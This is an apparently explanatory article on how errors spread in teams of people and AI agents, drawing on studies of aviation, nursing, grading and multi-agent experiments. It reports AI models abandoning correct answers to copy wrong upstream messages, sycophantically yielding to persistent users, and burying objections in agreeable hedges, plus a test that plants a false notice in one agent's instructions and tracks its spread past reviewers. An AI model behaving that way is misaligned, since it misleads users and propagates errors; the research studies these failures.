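# How errors spread in teams of people and AI agents, and how the speed of correction affects them

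## The stages between a mistake and its correction

Error propagation in teams occurs when one contributor's mistake enters the work of others. Safety researchers have long studied it in cockpits, operating theatres and control rooms, where people act on readings and calculations from colleagues. It now also matters in offices and laboratories where AI agents do part of the work. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions over several steps, using tools, messages or files. A mixed team has at least one person and at least one AI agent contributing to shared work.

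The damage a mistake does in a team of people and AI agents plausibly depends on how long it goes uncorrected. Klamar, Horvath and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Error Management Culture*, offer a rule of thumb from research on human organisations that the faster people detect an error, the better their chances of limiting its consequences. Controlled experiments on the speed of correction in mixed teams are scarce, and most of the evidence comes from groups made up only of people or only of AI agents. Even for people, the evidence is patchy. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Team Errors in Digital Control Rooms*, note that research on nuclear plants has concentrated on individual errors, although investigations of actual events show that team errors contribute significantly.

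Suppose a wholesaler received 1,200 orders in March, but a clerk types 12,000 when entering the total in a shared file. An AI agent copies that figure from the file into its weekly summary. A second agent bases a sales forecast on the summary, and a manager buys stock to match the forecast. Nobody catches the mistake. Slips like the clerk's are ordinary. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a person and several AI agents running experiments together. At one point the person supplied a value that was off by a factor of ten, and the agents caught it.

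### Error and harm

An error is an unintended departure from a goal, fact or standard, a definition that closely follows Klamar and colleagues. It excludes bad luck and deliberate violations. *Collective Failure* (Bell and Kozlowski, 2011), a review of research on errors in human teams, requires that the failure was potentially avoidable, so a power cut that wiped a file would not qualify. A clerk who inflated a figure on purpose would be committing a violation. However, *Development and Validation of a human error management taxonomy* (Bove, 2002), a thesis on air traffic control, counts deliberate breaches of procedure as errors because they are an important group of bad decisions.

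Harm is the loss that an error may cause. The figure in the file is an error as soon as the clerk types it, but the harm begins when the manager pays for stock that nobody wants. If someone repairs the chain before then, the error causes no harm.

*Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts* summarises the psychologist James Reason's division of errors by where they arise. Slips and lapses are errors in carrying out an adequate plan, and mistakes are errors in the plan itself. The clerk's extra zero is a slip. The manager's purchase looks more like a mistake, because it went as planned but the plan relied on a false number. Engineers use the same words differently. In the terminology of *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a fault puts a system into an error state, which can lead to a failure, so an engineer might call the keystroke the fault and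 the wrong forecast the failure.

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which studies groups of AI agents without people, distinguishes two kinds of error. Factuality errors contradict an external reference for the task. Faithfulness errors contradict the material the agent was working from or are not supported by it. The summary at the wholesaler contains only a factuality error, because the first agent copied its source correctly. Even a careful check will therefore miss the error if it only compares the summary with the file.

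### Handoff and adoption

A handoff is the point at which one contributor's output becomes another's input. The example has three handoffs, from file to summary, from summary to forecast, and from forecast to manager. An error can arise at a handoff even when both contributors are competent. Bell and Kozlowski recount the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, a NASA spacecraft. One team supplied acceleration data in English units and another used metric units in its calculations, so the navigators underestimated the effect of the thrusters by a factor of 4.45. In work on AI agents alone, *AgentAsk* (2025) treats every message from one agent to another as a place where something could go wrong, and analyzes 824 execution logs in this way.

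Adoption occurs when a contributor uses a wrong claim as a premise, rather than only mentioning it or passing it along. Xie and colleagues count a claim as adopted if the agent's output logically entails it, or if the output's conclusion would no longer hold once the claim was removed from the agent's context, meaning all the text from which it generates its answer. The second agent's forecast depends on the number 12,000 even if it never contains that number, so a simple text search could miss the adoption. The search would also wrongly flag an agent that wrote "the file has 12,000 orders for March, which is probably a typing error", because that agent mentioned the figure without adopting it.

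The share of contributors who have adopted a given error at a given time is its coverage. Xie and colleagues write $s_i(t)$ for the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the error at round $t$, and average over the $n$ agents:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(t).$$

In a single observed case, each $s_i(t)$ is 0 or 1, so the formula reduces to a count of the contributors who have adopted the error. Coverage can also fall when contributors drop the error. The recovery rate is the chance per round that a contributor who has adopted an error drops it, and in the model of Xie and colleagues it combines forgetting, self-correction and outside verification. It applies to contributors who are still working, not to a finished summary, which does not change unless someone edits it.

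### Detecting, telling, correcting

Even when somebody could have stopped an error, a team can fail to recover from it at three points, according to a 1999 proposal by Kunihide Sasou and James Reason that Bove summarises. The other members may not detect the error. They may detect it but not indicate it, meaning that they don't bring it to the rest of the team's attention. Or they may indicate it, but the person who made it may not correct it.

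Each of these has happened in aviation, in teams made up only of people. Bove cites a Swedish incident in which a controller meant to clear an aircraft to flight level 260 but said 270. The pilot read 270 back, and neither the controller nor the colleague at the same position reacted, so detection failed. According to Bell and Kozlowski, both pilots of Southwest Airlines Flight 1455, which overran the runway at Burbank in 2000, knew that the approach was outside the limits for a normal landing. The first officer believed that the captain was already correcting it and did not mention it, so the crew never discussed the problem even though both pilots had detected it.

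Correction can also stall after someone has pointed out the mistake. In a British incident that Bove describes, a controller gave a Boeing 767 the wrong flight level, which sent it towards a 747. A support controller saw the climb on the radar display and spoke up. The controller replied that the aircraft was not on her frequency, although she had just talked to its pilot. Two colleagues had to try several times before she called the aircraft and gave an avoiding instruction.

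Separating noticing from fixing is useful because people don't always fix the errors they notice, and because one stage can be harder than the other. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* offers a small test of the difference in difficulty, with individual adults rather than teams. Participants missed 39 percent of the errors in unmarked passages, but when the errors were marked for them, they corrected only 7 percent inaccurately, so finding errors was much harder than fixing them. Text is easy to fix, though, and fixing may be the harder part when the error is in a flight path or a warehouse full of goods. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI models, between missing a problem in teamwork and recognising it without acting properly on it.

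Detection here means the moment a contributor notices the error. Acknowledgement means telling others that an error exists, whether or not anyone has repaired it, and corresponds to what Sasou and Reason call indication. Correction means replacing or repairing the wrong content. Self-recovery means an AI agent resolving its own error without outside help.

Bove has reservations about the three-stage scheme that matter for mixed teams. The scheme covers only failed recoveries, so it explains little about how teams succeed. It also focuses on one member catching another's error, although people detect most of their own errors themselves. Finally, it assumes that the person who made the error must correct it. At the wholesaler that person is the clerk, who does not control the forecast and may not know that it exists.

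Explanation, or finding out why the error occurred, is also missing. Bell and Kozlowski, following earlier work by Tom Kontogiannis, place it between detection and correction. Air traffic controllers can often skip it, as Bove observes, because they can separate two aircraft without knowing who misheard whom. If the manager notices that the forecast is absurd, however, someone has to trace it back through the summary to one cell in the file before anyone knows what to repair. In real recoveries, teams also return to earlier stages. They go back to telling when a warning is dismissed, and to looking for the cause when a repair does not work.

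### Adding up the delay

Correction delay is the time from the first appearance of an error to its correction. Since somebody has to notice the error and the right person has to hear of it before the repair can start, the delay is a sum:

$$D = d_{\text{detect}} + d_{\text{tell}} + d_{\text{repair}}.$$

The last term includes the time spent tracing the cause, and repeated warnings lengthen the middle term. If the clerk notices the mistake without help, the middle term is zero. Suppose instead that a colleague in accounts finds it, and that the team consists of the clerk, two agents, the manager and this colleague.

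| Time | Event | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:00 | The clerk types 12,000 | 1 of 5 |
| Monday 9:01 | The first agent writes the summary | 2 of 5 |
| Monday 9:03 | The second agent builds the forecast | 3 of 5 |
| Monday 14:00 | The manager orders stock | 4 of 5 |
| Thursday 9:00 | The colleague notices the figure | 4 of 5 |
| Thursday 11:00 | The colleague tells the clerk | 4 of 5 |
| Thursday 11:05 | The clerk corrects the file | 3 of 5 |

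The clerk reacted within five minutes, but the correction delay was 74 hours and 5 minutes, including 72 hours for detection. An instant repair would have shortened the total by about 0.1%.

A delay in reporting an error can do damage even when someone detects the error immediately. Bell and Kozlowski describe a medical student who saw a member of a surgical team insert a catheter without first sterilising the site. She was new to the unit, assumed that procedures for children differed, and kept quiet. She raised it on a ward round three days later, after the patient had developed an infection.

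The table also shows that the harm from a delay depends on which handoffs happen during it, not only on its total length. Halving the detection time would have saved 36 hours but made no difference to the manager, who had placed the order five hours after the slip. The correction had to arrive before 14:00 on Monday to protect the purchase, and within a minute to protect the summary. Bell and Kozlowski make the general point that in human teams, errors that outlast the action cycle (planning, acting and checking the outcome) are more likely to affect others in the organisation.

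### What the repair leaves untouched

At 11:05 on Thursday the file is right. The summary still has 12,000 orders in it, the forecast still rests on the summary, and the supplier is still packing the goods. A spreadsheet formula that pointed to the corrected cell would update itself, but the first agent wrote a sentence, and the sentence holds whatever the cell contained on Monday morning. Each product needs a repair of its own, with a delay of its own. For product $k$ it is

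$$D_k = D + d_{\text{reach},k} + d_{\text{redo},k},$$

where the added terms are the time until the correction gets to whoever is responsible for that product and the time that person or agent needs to redo the work. If the news never arrives, $D_k$ has no end.

The reach of a correction is the share of the error's users, human or AI, who receive the correction. Two agents and a manager used the clerk's figure. If the clerk changes the cell and tells nobody, the reach is zero, and if the clerk tells only the manager, it is one in three. The manager may be the most important one to tell, but the agents' documents will continue to circulate with the wrong figure.

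Sometimes it is better to retract a wrong number before finding the right one. Retraction means withdrawing a claim or product so that others stop relying on it. The clerk could have marked the March total as unreliable before looking up the true one, and the manager could withdraw the forecast before a new one exists. A retraction stops further adoption without supplying a replacement, so it can be quicker than a correction, but it leaves people with nothing to work from for a while.

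Residue is any trace of an error that remains in later work after the correction arrives. The second agent, for example, might recalculate the forecast from 1,200 orders but keep a paragraph explaining the "exceptional demand in March", which was based on the old number.

### What AI agents change

The same sequence could occur in a team made up only of people, with a junior analyst writing the summary and a senior analyst writing the forecast. There are still reasons to study teams of people and AI agents separately instead of relying on results from cockpits and hospitals.

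The most obvious difference is pace. Bell and Kozlowski suggest that a human team may have more time to catch an error when its effects are indirect, because several steps lie between the error and the failure. This assumes that steps take time. Two analysts might have taken days to do what the agents did in three minutes, and someone might have questioned the number in that time. When agents copy and act within seconds, people may have no more time to catch an error in a long chain than in a short one. Many instances of an agent can also work at once, so one wrong cell could end up in dozens of documents before a person opens any of them.

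Organisations use teams partly because members can catch one another's errors, and this works best when they overlook different things. If, for illustration, each checker misses 39 percent of errors, as the proofreaders did, two checkers whose misses are independent would both overlook an error about 15 percent of the time. If they had identical blind spots, that figure would stay at 39 percent and the second check would be worthless. Agents that run on the same underlying model may fall somewhere between these cases, but where they fall has to be measured.

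A mistake can also persist in an agent's memory. An agent works from the text in its context, which may include earlier messages, its own notes and documents it read days ago. After the clerk corrects the file, the first agent may still have Monday's summary in its context and use it to write the next one. People remember outdated figures too, but a colleague can ask them whether they know about the correction.

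Speed could also help the team. An agent that can spread a figure within a minute could, in principle, check it against the order records just as fast, or quickly trace and redo every document that depends on it. Whether agents do this depends on whether they notice the error and tell anyone.

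## How people and AI agents take over each other's mistakes

The second agent at the wholesaler had only the summary to work from, so it could hardly have avoided using the clerk's figure of 12,000. If it had also had the order records, which showed 1,200, it might have trusted them, or it might still have based its forecast on the summary. To find out which is more likely, researchers have to set the same task twice with the same evidence, including the wrong message only once.

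Such experiments exist for handoffs between AI agents, and they are fairly well controlled. Experiments on handoffs between people and AI usually involve a real person or a real AI, but not both. Researchers who study people often write the "AI" output themselves, and those who study models usually have a script play the user.

### From one agent to another

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of AI agents, with no people involved. An upstream agent wrote out its reasoning and an answer to a question, and a downstream agent, the receiver, then gave the final answer. The receiver also had complete evidence of its own, such as the relevant text passages or the description of a database. The researchers kept this evidence fixed and changed only the message, which was the original, an empty placeholder, or a rewritten version that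 argued for the opposite conclusion.

The 750 questions came from five standard test sets. BIRD tests database querying, DROP tests reading comprehension, and HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and LBMusique test whether a model can combine facts from several passages. Five language models served as receivers. The upstream agent was usually gpt-4o-mini, a small, now dated OpenAI model, which got between 13 and 61 percent of the questions wrong, depending on the test set.

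Gong and colleagues counted a question as solvable for a receiver if the receiver answered it correctly from the evidence alone in at least two of three attempts. Of the 2,667 combinations of question and receiver that met this standard, receivers got 297 (11.1 percent) wrong after reading the upstream message. The rate varied widely. Kimi K2.6 got 24 of its 75 solvable database questions wrong (32 percent), while gpt-4o-mini got only 1 of 67 wrong on 2WikiMultihopQA.

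These percentages understate the danger of a wrong message because the upstream agent was right in many of the 2,667 cases. A separate test used only HotpotQA questions that the receiver could answer correctly on its own but the upstream agent had got wrong. In that test, gpt-4o-mini abandoned its correct answer on 17 of 64 questions, DeepSeek V3.2 on 10 of 64, and Kimi K2.6 on 3 of 70.

The researchers audited 82 of the lost answers and found that in 77 of them the receiver had copied the specific wrong answer in the message. If each question had only five plausible wrong answers, chance would produce a match about one time in five. So the message did not simply confuse the agent and make it worse at everything.

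The results with rewritten messages support the same conclusion. When the upstream agent had been right on HotpotQA, the average score was 90.8 percent without its message, 96.0 with the original and 57.0 with a version the researchers had changed to reach a wrong conclusion. When the upstream agent had been wrong, the score was 57.4 without its message, 37.0 with the original and 66.7 with a corrected version. In a stricter test, the researchers changed only the answer line and at most one other sentence of a correct message. This made gpt-4o-mini abandon 12 of 48 right answers on LBMusique, 9 of 81 on HotpotQA and 1 of 33 on the database questions. Kimi K2.6 was hardly affected on any of the test sets.

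### Deference, order and second thoughts

On HotpotQA, the source label on a draft made little difference to how many answers gpt-4o-mini lost. The label should have mattered if the agent was copying wrong answers out of something like deference to a colleague. The model lost the 17 answers mentioned above when the prompt attributed the draft to a teammate, 16 when it called the source an unverified tool, and 18 when it named no source. It still lost 16 when told that the evidence took precedence over the draft. Without any draft, it lost 1.

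Another possibility is that what receivers read first affects how they interpret everything after it. To test this, Gong and colleagues had receivers answer from the evidence before they saw the message. Answering first did not weaken the effect on any of the four question-answering sets.

Finally, a second look at a question may produce some right answers whatever the message contains. To check this, the researchers put both versions of the receiver through the same review step, but showed one of them a placeholder instead of the message. Among the HotpotQA questions that the upstream agent had got wrong, gpt-4o-mini answered 34 correctly only without the message and 5 correctly only with it, a larger difference than reviewing alone can produce.

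Asking receivers to reason step by step did not reliably help. The receivers had noticed the evidence they were given. For example, one question asked which of two film directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, is from the US. The evidence said that Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut, and DeepSeek V3.2 answered Richter when it worked alone. When it saw its teammate's answer, it wrote that the teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", but then chose Wang too "for consistency". In nearly all of 60 such cases from the two stronger models, the receiver cited relevant evidence and still followed the wrong answer. A model's written reasoning does not always show how it reached its answer, so it is unclear whether the teammate's answer replaces the receiver's own reasoning or the receiver merely gives it too much weight.

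These results all concern short, checkable answers, with perfect evidence provided. The rates could be higher or lower for a market report, or when the agent has to find its own evidence.

### Why the average hides the problem

None of this means that agents should stop reading each other's work. When the upstream answer was right, the message helped in all 25 combinations of receiver and test set. Gong and colleagues define the value of a message as the difference it makes to the average score $A$:

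$$\tau = A_{\text{shown}} - A_{\text{hidden}}.$$

In decision theory, extra information cannot hurt someone who is free to ignore it, so $\tau$ should never fall below zero. For receivers with their own evidence, $\tau$ averaged −0.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.1 to +3.3. Although the average was close to zero, the messages changed many answers in both directions. On the four test sets for which the paper lists both counts, they turned 274 right answers wrong and 202 wrong answers right.

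Whether a model benefits from reading other agents' messages depends on how well it does alone. On 2WikiMultihopQA, gpt-4o-mini solved 67 of 120 questions alone, and reading the messages corrected 29 of its wrong answers and spoiled 1 right one. Qwen3.6-Plus solved 100 of the same questions alone, and the same messages corrected 3 answers and spoiled 7. A stronger model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to lose, so putting the best model last in the chain does not guarantee that it will correct the others' mistakes.

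A message with a wrong answer can still help the agent that receives it. When Kimi K2.6 was the upstream agent on LBMusique, its wrong messages lowered the receiver's score by 22.8 points on questions the receiver could solve alone, but raised it by 19.1 points on questions it couldn't. Kimi's reasoning often contained the right answer before reaching a wrong conclusion. Deleting every doubtful message would lose this help, and Gong and colleagues found that deleting messages recovered lost accuracy only where the upstream answer was wrong.

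### From AI to people

People who check AI output face a similar choice, but they must also decide whether objecting is worth the effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a suggested value, which the participant had to accept or mark as incorrect. The researchers wrote the suggestions by hand and modelled the errors on ones that language models had made in the same kind of task.

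Half of the participants only had to mark errors, while the other half also had to type the correct value. Those who had to type the value made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. They could not mark an error without correcting it, so someone who suspected a figure was wrong but could not find the right one had a reason to let it pass. Beck and colleagues suggest having different people mark errors and correct them.

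However, accuracy did not fall. It was 68 percent with the typing requirement and 66 percent without it, and the difference disappeared in statistical models that accounted for who the participants were. The extra work had also made people less likely to reject correct values, and the two effects cancelled out. This balance depends on how often the AI is wrong. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the score contained errors, far more than a useful tool would make. The balance also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, since a wrongly rejected figure may only waste a colleague's time, while a wrongly accepted one enters the data set as a verified number.

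The kind of error mattered more than the form. Participants caught 82 percent of the suggestions with a garbled value, but only 31 percent of those that broke the reporting rules printed on the screen. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference. Among participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who were sceptical of AI let fewer errors through. They also rejected more correct values, but were more accurate overall.

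*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece that varied who had supposedly made a suggestion, which Beck and colleagues did not do. Each teacher saw a student's work with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, which made the suggestion harsh, and others saw work that deserved a 2, which made it lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to either a colleague or an AI system. Teachers also had a list of which of the five answers were right, so they could work out the fair grade.

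The outcome was how far the teacher's grade was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 points away. With a harsh suggestion, the average distance was about 1.4 points if the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.6 if it came from an AI. After adjustment for teachers' characteristics, the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). With a lenient suggestion, the average distances were 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI, too close to tell apart.

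The label mattered in only one direction, and the teachers' grades were well below the fair grade no matter who was said to have proposed the 5. Because every teacher saw a suggested grade, the experiment measures the added effect of the AI label but not the effect of the 5 itself. Younger teachers and those confident with technology seemed more likely to accept a harsh AI grade, although the differences between groups are uncertain.

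In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou explains the asymmetry by saying that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". This explanation may be right, but the teachers' ratings support it only weakly. Teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both situations, though the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh. They also gave these ratings after setting their own grade, so some may have been justifying that grade.

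The largest effects come from a nursing experiment in which the AI was a prediction algorithm, not a language model. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports that 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about the patient. Participants did 53 to 67 percent better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when the predictions were most misleading. Some of the worst results came from routine cases that nurses handled easily without help. When shown a misleading prediction, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse.

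Everyone in this experiment could also see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. In some conditions the screen highlighted the relevant data, but Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that this highlighting had very little influence compared with the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar. Most of the participants were undergraduates, so experienced nurses might do better, but experience doesn't guarantee it. In experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues, reported by the trade publication DHInsights, doctors treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly sorted by how well they would respond to treatment. The doctors' judgements followed the AI's categories even though the outcomes they saw contradicted those categories, and the doctors did no better than laypeople had in an earlier study.

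People become more careful when they can see an AI fail. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, knowing that a success would earn them 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Beck and colleagues had made the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong, and found no effect on later checking. One likely reason for the difference is that the bidders had seen a summary of the tool's failures, whereas Beck's participants had to discover the errors themselves.

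### From people to AI

The clerk's slip passed from a person to an agent. Most of what researchers know about this direction comes from work on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what a user says even when it is wrong. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added a user's opinion to each problem, consisting of a wrong answer and a reason for it. Every model configuration tested did worse, and the most damaging reasons by far were wrong arguments that another model had produced for the same exercise. Something similar can happen in a mixed team when someone pastes one agent's faulty analysis into a second agent's window and presents it as their own view.

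A user's wrong belief lowers accuracy more in some models and settings than in others. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), all three models sometimes repeated the user's mistake, but Doubao kept almost the same overall accuracy when its reasoning mode was on. An instruction against sycophancy raised another model's accuracy by at most 7.2 percentage points.

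Models are more likely to accept a mistake when someone persists in it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) looks only at questions that the models still answered correctly after the researchers had swapped the answer options, which showed that they knew the answers. The models abandoned more of these answers after several rounds of wrong opinions than after a single round. In an example from *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), a scripted user insists that swimming straight after a meal causes dangerous stomach cramps. The model corrects the claim, holds its position through three rounds of objections, and endorses the claim on the fifth turn.

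A user can also make a model abandon a right answer just by asking whether it is sure, without proposing another answer. In the experiments of *Not One Belief* (2026), such challenges made models abandon right answers but not correct wrong ones, so asking could only do harm. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports a more favourable result. When a model cannot finish its reasoning, caving in and correcting itself behave like two outcomes of a single tendency to change the answer. When it has room to reason, the two become distinct and self-correction is the larger effect. Differences in how much the models could write before answering may explain part of the conflict, but probably not all of it. In the meantime, a manager who doubts a figure would do better to tell the agent what looks wrong with it than to ask "are you sure?".

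Even a model that recognises a user's mistake may not stop it from spreading. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines how models reply, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, to users who state something false while looking for information. The models tended to obscure their objections with agreeable phrases and hedges, and how they phrased an objection was related to how well it corrected people's beliefs. For example, a clerk who has the number of orders wrong could easily miss the warning in "Great, with 12,000 orders March was a strong month, though you may want to confirm the total".

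### What makes adoption likelier

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) raises the possibility that models update on claims in their context regardless of who makes them, whereas the word "sycophancy" implies that they are trying to please someone. Its experiments have a user and an outside source back different wrong answers, and also vary whether the user can see the reply. The label test by Gong and colleagues fits this simpler explanation, since their receivers copied an unverified tool about as readily as a teammate. The Greek teachers did respond to the label, but only for harsh grades. Marking every AI draft as unverified may therefore change how an organisation's staff read it, but have much less effect on its agents.

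AIs seem more likely to accept a mistake from a person or another AI when it comes with reasons. Changing only the conclusion of a message misled some of Gong's receivers, but rewriting the whole message with supporting arguments misled more of them. The dice experiments found the same advantage for plausible arguments. Teams ask contributors to explain their work so that others can check it, but an explanation also makes a wrong answer more convincing.

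Both people and agents accept more errors when they can't easily judge the answer themselves. Beck's participants missed most of the errors they had to apply a rule to find. On HotpotQA, gpt-4o-mini followed 61 of 100 wrong upstream answers, 38 of them on questions it couldn't have answered alone.

General warnings look weak by comparison. The instructions for Gong's database questions already included a warning to every receiver that the draft might be wrong, yet this was the test set with the 32 percent loss. In an experiment with people, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 percent of participants who had been warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's advice, compared with 81.6 percent of the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in their estimates of how often the AI had been wrong, so the warning seems to have made people more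 alert without giving them a much clearer idea of how reliable the tool was.

### Whether evidence of one's own protects

Gong and colleagues also tested receivers with and without evidence, which bears on whether the second agent would have corrected the forecast if it had held the order records. The table gives the average scores of gpt-4o-mini as receiver, in percent.

| Test set | Neither | Evidence only | Message only | Both |
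|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 4.7 | 38.7 | 31.3 | 40.0 |
| LBMusique | 14.6 | 46.2 | 52.5 | 53.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 25.7 | 52.4 | 72.3 | 74.1 |
| HotpotQA | 33.1 | 72.9 | 67.4 | 67.2 |
| DROP | 14.2 | 63.6 | 86.0 | 86.8 |

As expected, the message helped less when the receiver had evidence. On HotpotQA, the message raised the score from 33.1 to 67.4 for a receiver without evidence, but lowered it from 72.9 to 67.2 for a receiver with it. Yet the last two columns are nearly the same except on BIRD. Evidence alone raised the HotpotQA score by almost 40 points, but it added nothing once the receiver had the message, even though half of the upstream answers were wrong and the receiver could have used the evidence to correct many of them. On DROP, for which the paper gives these scores for all five receivers, evidence added at most 2.5 points once the message was present, but it had less to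 add there because the upstream agent was usually right. An agent with both the order records and the summary might well have copied the summary.

The experiments with people don't include such a clear comparison, but in all of them the participants had the information they needed to disagree. The teachers had a list of right and wrong answers, the nurses had the vital signs, and Beck's workers had the table in front of them. Many still disagreed only partly or not at all. The evidence sometimes helped, particularly when people could see the error at a glance.

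Radiologists are a partial exception. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and, on average, did not perform better with access to them. This is compatible with the nursing results, since a person can underrate an AI in general and still follow it when it is badly wrong. Specialists may also trust their own reading more than students do, although the doctors in Viñas's experiments were specialists of a sort too.

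The radiologists also treated their own information and the AI's prediction as statistically independent. When the two rest partly on the same evidence, a radiologist who does this will give too much weight to their agreement.

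## How the structure of a team spreads or dampens an error

The experiments on adoption followed an error across a single handoff. In a larger team, the same wrong figure can reach a contributor from several colleagues, or return to whoever introduced it and look like confirmation. How far an error spreads therefore depends on who reads whose work, even if all contributors are equally easy to mislead. Researchers have studied this in teams made up only of AI agents, so applying the evidence in this section to people is an extrapolation.

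### The spread equation

Xie and colleagues model the spread of an error much as epidemiologists model an infection. Time runs in rounds, and $a_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $i$ reads the output of agent $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. In each round, an agent that has adopted the error drops it with probability $\delta$, the recovery rate. An agent that has not adopted it can pick it up from any colleague whose output it reads. Each colleague with the error gets one chance per round to pass it on, which succeeds with probability $\beta$. The adoption probability $s_i(t)$ then changes as follows:

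$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta a_{ij}s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The first term covers an agent that already had the error and kept it, and the second covers an agent that picked it up. The product is the chance that no colleague passes the error on, so the square bracket is the chance that at least one does. With $\beta = 0.37$, an agent adopts the error 37 percent of the time after reading one colleague that has it, and 60 percent of the time after reading two.

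Suppose five agents all read each other, one starts with the error, and none of them ever drops it. With the same $\beta$, the equation gives an expected coverage of 50 percent after one round, 80 percent after two and 95 percent after three. If the five agents form a one-way chain instead, the error can reach at most one more agent per round, however persuasive it is.

The equation assumes that colleagues influence an agent independently of each other, which is doubtful when two of them have copied the same summary. It also gives every link the same $\beta$ and every agent the same $\delta$.

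### When a small error grows

At first, hardly anyone has the error, so $1-s_i(t)$ is close to 1 and the product reduces to a simple sum. The equation for the whole team then becomes

$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \bigl[(1-\delta)I + \beta A\bigr]\,\mathbf{s}(t),$$

where $\mathbf{s}$ lists the agents' probabilities, $A$ is the table of all the $a_{ij}$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. In a team with loops, repeating this step eventually multiplies the error by about $(1-\delta)+\beta\rho(A)$ per round. The number $\rho(A)$, called the spectral radius, measures how densely the team is connected. The error grows if the multiplier exceeds 1, which gives the condition

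$$\beta\rho(A) > \delta.$$

The spectral radius $\rho(A)$ is 4 for five agents who all read each other (a mesh) and 2 for a star, in which a hub exchanges messages with four workers who don't read each other. It is 0 for a one-way chain, so the condition can never hold, yet an error can still travel from one end to the other. The spectral radius depends only on links that form loops, through which an error can return and reinforce itself, so it isn't useful for analyzing a one-way pipeline like the wholesaler's.

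Xie and colleagues estimated $\beta$ and $\delta$ from teams of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials per layout. The table also includes $\beta\rho(A)$, calculated from their estimates.

| Layout | $\beta$ | $\delta$ | $\beta\rho(A)$ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |

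A fourth layout, a chain with a few return links, had a recovery rate of 0.020 and a final coverage of 82 percent. The recovery rate $\delta$ is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so no recovery rate could have prevented early growth in the star or the mesh. An agent that dropped the error would soon have read it again in another agent's message. Containing the error would have required fewer links or a lower $\beta$. A layer that screens messages between agents seems to lower $\beta$. In a separate test, it reduced the fitted value in one star-shaped team from 0.42 to 0.07.

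The recovery rates probably describe how text travels through a layout better than how often agents correct themselves. The trials tracked the spread of a random codeword, and an agent counted as having adopted it if the codeword appeared in its output. The codeword was not a false claim, so the agents had no reason to drop it. The researchers also stopped tracking a trial once all five agents had the codeword and filled in the remaining rounds as full coverage, so the data could not include any later recovery. Two further fits in the paper, to teams running without safeguards, gave recovery rates of 0.08 and 0.10.

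### A false notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues ran a more realistic test with six frameworks, which are software packages for building teams of agents. Each team had three or four agents. The researchers put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into one agent's standing instructions and recorded which agents relied on it. LangChain and MetaGPT arrange their agents in a chain, LangGraph and CrewAI in a star, and AutoGen and CAMEL in a mesh. In five of the six teams, every agent came to rely on the notice. In the LangChain team, an average of 89.2 percent did. The notice advanced one agent at a time in the chains. In the stars, the share of agents relying on it jumped once the hub had adopted it, and in the meshes it reached every agent within three steps.

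Some of the teams that reached full coverage had a reviewer, but this did not help, and the way the frameworks pass work along may explain why. CrewAI's reviewer answered to the manager and did not read the other workers' raw messages. MetaGPT's reviewer read the requirements, the design and the code, but the notice had entered the project before any of these existed. All three were based on the notice, so comparing them with each other would not expose it.

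The researchers planted the notice in standing instructions, which developers train models to follow, so adopting it was close to obeying an order. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how an ordinary wrong figure in a colleague's message would spread.

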